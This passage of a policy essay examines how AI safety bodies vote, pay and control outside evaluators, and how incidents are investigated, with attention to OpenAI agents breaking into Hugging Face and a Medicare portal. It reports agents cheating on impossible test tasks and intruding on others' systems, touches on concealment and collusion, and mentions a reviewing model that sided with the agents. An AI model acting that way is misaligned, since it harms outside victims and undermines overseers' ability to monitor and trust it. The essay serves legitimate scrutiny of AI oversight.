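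The board of six payers and three public members would fail the safety test because developers hold two-thirds of the seats. To pass the test, a nine-seat board could have no more than three developers. Three developers cannot approve anything alone, but whether they can block a decision depends on the threshold. They cannot block under a two-thirds threshold, because the other six members have exactly the votes required. A three-quarters threshold requires seven votes, so the three developers could block a decision.

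The aim in NERC's 2018 draft manual is that no two interest categories can dominate and no single one can defeat a proposal. Ten segments of equal weight meet both conditions, because one segment has a tenth of the vote and two have a fifth.

The weak point of any balance rule is how it defines its categories. An AI body could count developers of closed models, developers of open models, cloud providers and chip makers as four separate interests. Each could hold less than a third of the seats while together they held all of them. Some firms also belong in several of these categories. The CA/Browser Forum handles a similar problem by making a company that qualifies as both an issuer and a software maker choose one group.

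### What a high threshold costs

A high threshold protects a minority from a majority that writes rules to suit itself. Five large developers might adopt a test that costs $10 million per model, which they can easily afford but a sixth member cannot. If the rule needs unanimous consent, they have to find a cheaper test or help the sixth company pay. Companies are also more likely to follow a rule they have agreed to, which matters in a body that cannot punish them. A company that holds out may be right that the test is faulty.

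The same protection allows one company to stop a sound safety rule. Suppose each of six companies independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given proposal. The chance that all six accept it is 53 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for at least five and 98 per cent for at least four. With twelve companies and a unanimity rule, the chance falls to 28 per cent. These figures exaggerate the danger of deadlock, because companies talk to one another and revise their proposals, but those revisions can weaken the rule. In the example of the wait before release, requiring four votes produced a wait of 30 days. Requiring five would produce 14 days, and requiring unanimity would produce no wait, because the least willing company would not accept one.

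Whether a high threshold favours caution depends on what happens if the vote fails. Under a five-of-six rule, two reluctant companies can block a limit if companies are free to release models until the board adopts one. If a dangerous model must instead stay unreleased until five of six members approve it, two cautious members can block the release. Competitors could abuse this stricter default to delay a rival's product, which is a reason to give the decision to people who don't sell competing products.

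### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit of this kind on AI development itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go beyond a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

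Log-perplexity is the average logarithm of the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, with the minus sign removed. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's figures, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for models that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, which corresponds to about two continuations.

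Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but by the following day no other developer had signed an agreement and the press had found no public replies from them. Around the same time, Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that people could hardly keep control of AI that improved itself without constraint, as Asianet Newsable reported, but this warning did not amount to accepting a particular limit.

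A commitment like this binds only the companies that make it, whereas board members who lose a vote normally have to accept the result or leave. A company that refuses cannot stop the others from limiting themselves, but it can keep training while they wait, and they may decide that waiting is no longer worthwhile. A developer might therefore sign only on condition that its rivals do. Requiring all six leading developers to sign before the limit takes effect gives each of them a veto. If only four have to sign, the limit will probably start sooner, but two competitors could ignore it.

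A company can also stop scaling without anyone else's vote, though this cannot protect the public from a model that someone else builds. According to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Pachocki wrote in a September essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were required.

Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman connected the idea to the White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies agreed to develop safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A limit agreed on the same basis would last only as long as each company chose to respect it.

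The choice of measure could divide the companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split a word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in sixteen. If the word is a single token, its log-perplexity is 2.77. If it consists of two tokens with a probability of one in four each, the average per token is 1.39, although both models predict the word equally well. A limit on log-perplexity per token would therefore stop Anthropic earlier. OpenAI staff replied that Pachocki had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Davidmanheim complained that a fair proposal would not leave competitors to ask for that adjustment.

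Critics also doubt that a perplexity limit would restrain the abilities that matter. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a developer could deliberately worsen its score while barely reducing the abilities it cared about, and that the limit would not affect later stages of training. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most measures but agreed that a rule covering only the first stage was not enough. Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

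Perplexity has supporters outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one way of tracking progress. He quoted a METR employee who thought it much better than computing power alone, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. A limit that combined perplexity with other measurements, as Pachocki suggests, might meet some of the objections, but it would also give companies more details to disagree about.

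Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would decide when the milestone had been reached. If each company judges for itself, the limit restrains only the companies that want it. If five of six signatories must agree to lift it, any two can keep it in place, which favours caution until an impatient company withdraws. Lowering the threshold to four would make withdrawal less tempting, but four companies eager to resume could then outvote two that still saw a danger.

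### Which AI bodies publish a threshold

Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor MLCommons says in its public description of its governance or membership how many members must agree to a decision. If the Forum's six company directors decide by simple majority, no single company can block a safety recommendation. If they must be unanimous, any one company can block it, and outsiders might never learn of the proposal.

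The number of members who must agree is less clear for bodies that belong to a larger organisation. The Linux Foundation's bylaws govern its own board and do not necessarily specify how many of Appia's members must approve a criterion. OASIS Open, the parent of the Coalition for Secure AI, has its own procedures for the projects it hosts. In both cases, finding the threshold would require the project's charter as well as the parent's rules.

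Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced a voting threshold for their planned standards authority. If the three begin with one vote each, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority would both require two votes. A three-quarters majority would require all three, giving each founder a veto.

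## Who controls a shared test and its results

Few of the decisions in a shared safety test need to go to a board. Someone has to choose the hazards, write the questions, get access to the model, score its answers, hear the developer's objections and publish the result.

The fullest public example is AILuminate, the safety benchmark that MLCommons released in December 2024. Version 1.0 sends a chat system thousands of prompts written to draw out harmful answers and grades the system by the number of harmful answers it gives (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025, *AILuminate*).

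### AILuminate from start to finish

In 2025 MLCommons listed dues of $90,000 a year for a company with at least 500 employees, plus a joining fee of the same amount. Smaller companies paid a fifth of that. Academics join free and can vote after six months.

The voting members elect the board, which had ten directors in December 2025, according to MLCommons' *Leadership*. Eight came from companies (Alibaba, Google, Graphcore, Intel, Meta, Myrtle.ai, Nvidia and Qualcomm), one was a Harvard professor and one worked for MLCommons. Most of these companies make or design chips, because MLCommons began with tests of how fast hardware runs AI. A chip maker has less to lose from a chatbot's bad safety grade than the chatbot's developer does, though the developer may be its customer. Alibaba, Google and Meta develop chatbots that AILuminate could grade. OpenAI, Anthropic and consumer groups had no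 seats.

The AI Risk and Reliability working group, which assembles the benchmark, is open to everyone. For some of MLCommons' hardware tests, only members can take part in the work, and affiliates may only listen. The contributors to the AILuminate paper came from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind, RAND, NASA, several universities and Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group that studies online harm. MLCommons' public membership terms do not include a procedure for settling disagreements in the working group. If the group discusses each issue until nobody objects, the people whose employers pay them to attend every meeting will probably have the most influence.

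The choice of hazards limits what the test can measure. Version 1.0 has twelve categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, defamation, and advice that only a qualified doctor or lawyer should give. All of them concern what a chatbot writes in reply to a single message. A model could earn a good grade and still break into someone's computer when running as an agent, or unfairly reject loan applicants.

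The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test, because a developer that had seen the official prompts could train its model to refuse those and little else. The secrecy only works if employees of the tested companies, some of whom help to build the benchmark, never see the secret half. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the official prompts are fair, so they have to judge by the practice set.

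Access to a model depends on whether the developer has released it. Anyone can download and test an open model, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR's *Featured Research* marks those evaluations "no company involvement". A model available only through the developer's own service is harder to test without cooperation, because the developer can close the tester's account. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent.

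A set of AI models checks whether each answer breaks the benchmark's written standard, because people could not read so many answers for every system. Every grade except "Excellent" depends on a comparison with a reference system built from openly available models. A system is "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many harmful answers as the reference, "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" if it gives up to three times as many, and "Poor" beyond that. "Excellent" has a fixed standard of fewer than one harmful answer in a thousand.

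The choice of reference system can change a model's grade even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot answers 4 per cent of the prompts harmfully. If the reference system answers 2 per cent harmfully, the chatbot has twice as many harmful answers and is graded "Fair". If MLCommons picks a weaker reference that fails on 3 per cent, the same chatbot is graded "Good". A relative scale lets the designers raise the standard as the technology improves, but the choice of reference deserves as much scrutiny as the prompts.

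It is unclear whether a developer can stop MLCommons from publishing a score. The membership terms list "benchmark submissions and public results" among the benefits for paying companies, but do not cover withdrawing a submission or delaying a grade. A company that fears a poor result for an unreleased model can choose not to submit it. Whether it can block a score for a model already on the market depends on rules that MLCommons' public description of membership does not include.

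Some evidence suggests that the benchmark's developers are willing to disclose its faults. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of version 0.5 listed problems that could give users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing these problems for version 1.0, and they recorded further ones even where they had no remedy. Outsiders would not have found all of these faults from the published grades. But this openness is only weak evidence that members would be as candid about bad grades, because a bad grade embarrasses the member who receives it far more than a flaw in the shared method embarrasses any one member.

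### When a contract replaces the vote

Most testing of unreleased models happens under a contract between one developer and one evaluator. No other company has a say, which removes the risk of competitors protecting or attacking one another. But the developer chooses the evaluator and can choose a different one next time. Some of these contracts bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If the developer also defines what is confidential, it may be able to veto any finding that depends on evidence from inside the company.

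Evaluators have nevertheless published serious criticism under such arrangements. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. The same month METR published a pilot study of the risk of AI agents causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's own summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

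Such a statement lets readers know whether the missing pages matter without revealing their contents, but it is only as reliable as the evaluator. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also soften its wording before any company asks. METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers affected how they drafted and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in.

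### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what they signed

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems over weeks or months, instead of testing a finished model from outside. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting such evaluators publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, and OpenAI soon promised assessors "editorial independence".

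Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

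Anthropic announced its agreement with METR later in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that Anthropic has compared this arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank cannot tell to leave, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

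OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its role is therefore closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

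| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who decides on publication | What the developer can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | Anything, since it can refuse approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than the first tier | The evaluator | Some details, but the evaluator can object publicly |
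| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Nearly what the company's risk assessors see, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | METR | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI pilot (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved staff | Apollo, with a restriction on what staff say | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

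The restriction in the last row could keep important information from readers. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. One reason for such a rule is that an engineer may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned a monitor.

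Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz thought the assessors were well chosen and the work valuable, but that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The published terms support that judgement, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague.

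### The dismissals at OpenAI

Contact between employees and evaluators was already sensitive at OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any, according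 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and called the firing pretextual. Wang warned that employees who work closely with outside groups could now expect the same treatment.

OpenAI said an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed in their open letter, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, also endorsed the letter's request that OpenAI keep working with outside assessors. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the Wall Street Journal had reported that the researchers allegedly passed confidential information to a safety organisation.

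OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but the November agreements include METR. They also feared that colleagues would become reluctant to talk, which is harder to test. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to say, so they may say nothing. A written list of permitted subjects would help both employees and the company.

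### Who pays the evaluator

METR's *Why donate?* says that METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, including donations that those employees direct. METR's *Updates* reports that other donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Relying on these donors protects METR from a developer that threatens to withhold a fee, but donors have priorities too. Philanthropists who worry about losing control of AI may pay for tests of that danger but not for tests of whether AI makes unfair loan decisions.

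AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage to promote AI auditing, has a similar rule. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale.

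Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. The two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. A harsh report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee, though Faculty may still do the work honestly. Anthropic's criteria for independence include holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture does not appear to meet the funding criterion, unless Anthropic applies it only to evaluators with the most access.

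### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

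The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for new audit rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of sites, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with these checks. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors, and the researchers checked some of those audits for comparison.

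Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

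The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28 per cent, relative to the comparison group, mostly at the worst polluters. The regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations, so factories had most reason to fear truthful reports of extreme readings.

The lesson for AI is that an auditor's honesty depends on who can hire and dismiss it, as well as on its character and professional rules. The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it doesn't show which change had the most effect. A body that copied only the common fund and let each developer keep choosing its evaluator could not assume the same result. Even though METR doesn't need developers' money, a developer that can refuse it access has some of the power that a Gujarati factory had by paying its auditor's fee.

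AI evaluation lacks several features of the Gujarat trial. The factories were legally required to undergo an audit and could not turn away an unwelcome auditor, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors able to measure smoke, but few organisations can examine the training of a frontier model, and some of those have commercial ties to the developer. A second team can also check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney. Another laboratory can check a benchmark result in the same way by rerunning the prompts, as with AILuminate, but this works poorly for a judgement such as whether a company's safety argument is convincing, because two honest evaluators could disagree.

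### Why developers want some control

The simplest reason is security. An evaluator with access to unreleased models becomes a target for thieves and may have weaker defences than the developer. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Some findings are also dangerous to disclose. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and a full account of what a model revealed when tested on those subjects might help someone build a weapon.

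Trade secrets are a more contentious reason. Developers fear that an embedded evaluator could carry an idea to a competitor. Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Monitoring evaluators could make staff less frank, and the bar on working at two companies, if it applied to whole organisations, would stop a group such as METR from comparing companies.

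Information can also be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. Anthropic does not give METR access to model architecture, for instance, although architecture partly determines whether a model reasons in words that people can read or in numbers that they can't. METR may be able to tell which from the model's output, but an evaluator that could not would have to leave a gap in its report. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a closed computing environment in which an auditor can run agreed analyses without copying the underlying material, but somebody must still decide which analyses to allow.

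### Proposed standards for independence

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith, and that all developers accept reports of flaws in a common format. These measures would help researchers who work without a contract. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations.

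The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 goes further, calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. It also opposes embedding a firm that has other significant business with the developer. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. In October METR added specific conditions: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would conflict with the pre-approval rule in Apollo's agreement.

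OpenAI published its own principles for safety assessments in September. Under these principles, the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

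Evaluators and developers agree in principle that the evaluator should control the findings. They disagree over who decides what counts as confidential and how long publication can wait. Software security offers a workable precedent for the timing of publication. Researchers who find a flaw often give the manufacturer 90 days to fix it, then publish even if it hasn't been fixed. A fixed period protects users while the company works on a fix, and the company cannot extend it merely by withholding consent. The precedent is less useful when a model's flaw has no known fix, because publishing after 90 days could help attackers, while waiting longer would leave users unaware of the danger.

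## Who investigates an incident and who sees the findings

The 90-day disclosure custom in software security is meant for cases where an outsider finds a flaw and tells the manufacturer. But when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's network, the developer has a record of what the agent did, and the victim may not know about the break-in.

What the victim can learn depends on what happens after the incident. The developer may share information with other companies so that they can prevent similar incidents, or report the incident to a public authority, usually because a law requires it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing leads to rules that suit neither. Somebody may also hold an incident review, which is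 a separate step because an authority can receive a report and never investigate.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Any participating company, when it chooses | The company, once an event meets the official definition | The developer, the victim or a public investigator |
| Who sees the evidence | Other participants, as far as the sender allows | The authority, as far as the report goes | The reviewers, as far as they have access or can compel it |
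| Who approves the conclusions | Nobody, since sharing need not produce any | The company writes the report, and the authority may question it | The reviewers, unless someone else can edit their work |
| Who is told | The participants | The authority, and others only if the rules say so | Whoever commissioned the review, and the public if the reviewers can publish |

The Forum treats incident response, the work of stopping an attack and repairing the damage, as separate from sharing and reporting. Its comparison of the three lists affected parties as participants only in response.

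### What Forum members tell one another

The agreement that the Forum's six member companies signed in March 2025 is voluntary and covers three categories of safety information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- Weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, which is training material that someone has altered to corrupt a model.
- Threats to the models, such as people who may try to steal them or tamper with them.
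- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

A member whose agent had broken into another company could presumably describe the agent's hacking ability as a capability of concern without naming that company.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, such as improving their threat detection, testing their models and repairing their own systems. None of the nine expressly covers warning an outsider. In its public descriptions of the agreement, the Forum doesn't say whether a recipient may pass information on to a government or to a business that uses the model.

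Suppose developer A finds a prompt that makes its model write working attack code, and the same prompt works on developer B's model. A tells B, and B blocks the prompt that afternoon. A hospital that uses B's model is now safer but doesn't know why. If B needs a month to block the prompt, the hospital stays exposed until then and has no right under the agreement to be warned.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and used them to strengthen their models and systems. The Forum has also used this material to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update doesn't give the number of warnings, an example of a repair or a breakdown by company, so readers can't tell whether all six members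 contribute equally or one supplies nearly everything.

The only evidence of success therefore comes from the Forum, whose board represents the same companies. The Forum has good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but a yearly count of warnings, with the typical time to repair, would help an attacker very little.

The companies founded the Forum with a mandate to share information with one another, governments and other "relevant stakeholders." The Forum now plans to bring in other frontier developers first and is exploring channels to governments. Its published terms currently give no government, user or victim a right to anything the members exchange.

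### Who controlled the Hugging Face reviews

Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 break-in by itself. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days later, according to Fortune (2026). Because Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it could tell the public on 16 July and publish its own technical account without asking OpenAI's permission.

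OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the incident on 21 July and promised a review under its Safety and Security Committee. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, for an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the outside reviewers published 91 pages (Fortune, 2026).

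*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the outside review in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had published a day earlier. The agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together.

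OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The test did contribute. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding was useful, but it also draws attention to a faulty test and away from how OpenAI trained and contained the agents.

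The agreement put both of those subjects out of scope. The reviewers could not ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, how far the agents had compromised anyone's security, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted an inquiry into root causes but accepted that a full one could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. Speed therefore explains part of the narrow scope. But readers had to rely on OpenAI's own report for the excluded subjects, and the outside reviewers did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

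OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. Three reviewers spent six days on site instead of the planned two and questioned nine researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.

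Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because nobody could read so many transcripts in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for most of the reading, also ran the remaining 5 per cent or so of the attacking agents. The reviewers noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

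OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general account of the scope and terms. It limited the reviewers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to the company, and removed some details of how the main model was trained. The reviewers also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they describe.

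The terms as described include no separate right to delay publication, but a right to redact can have a similar effect because the reviewers have to wait for the company to finish reading. The report appeared four weeks after the agreement, which is quick for an inquiry of this size.

Hugging Face was not a party to that agreement, although the reviewers used its account to check when it had cut off the agents. It partly made up for this by investigating its own systems. Other possible victims had less information. The review did not cover whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, and the reviewers withheld the names of outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. That may protect those services from embarrassment or further attack, but their customers cannot tell from the report whether they have reason to worry.

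MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and research groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation with outside auditors. A government investigator could have asked questions that OpenAI did not want to answer.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had not noticed that an OpenAI agent had entered its statistics portal, so it had no reason to start an inquiry. Most of the dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

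| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |
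| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have known about it for the first 54 days. It then waited at least 29 more days before telling the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told the agency much sooner, and agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

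During those 29 days, Services Australia could not fix the vulnerability, preserve evidence or check whether anyone else had exploited it. Patients could not act either, although the risk to them may have been small. OpenAI said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

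After learning of the breach, the Australian government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. At a senator's request, a minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise in person, but Sam Altman declined to appear. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and most of them cannot expect a hearing.

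The case also shows how the definition of a reportable incident can determine whether a breach must be reported. The Forum wants definitions tied to specific thresholds or kinds of harm, written with advice from the companies that must report. It argues that too many minor reports could obscure the serious ones, and would let companies decide whether to share many near misses. Under a rule that counted only serious harm, OpenAI might not have had to report the Medicare breach, despite the open security hole in a government server. A rule that covered unauthorised entry would have required a report.

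### Confidential reviews in the nuclear industry

The Forum cites nuclear power and aviation as industries to learn from, but the two investigate themselves in very different ways. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the country is a member, and members' dues pay for INPO's work.

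An INPO team that includes employees of other operators inspects each plant about every two years. The plant's managers receive its report and a rating, and the heads of the member companies learn how the plants compare. INPO does not publish the reports or the ratings.

INPO excludes the public to encourage candour. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit that her crew skips a check if the admission won't reach a newspaper or a plaintiff's lawyer. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read INPO's evaluations at the plant. But in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO's reports on plant incidents from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material.

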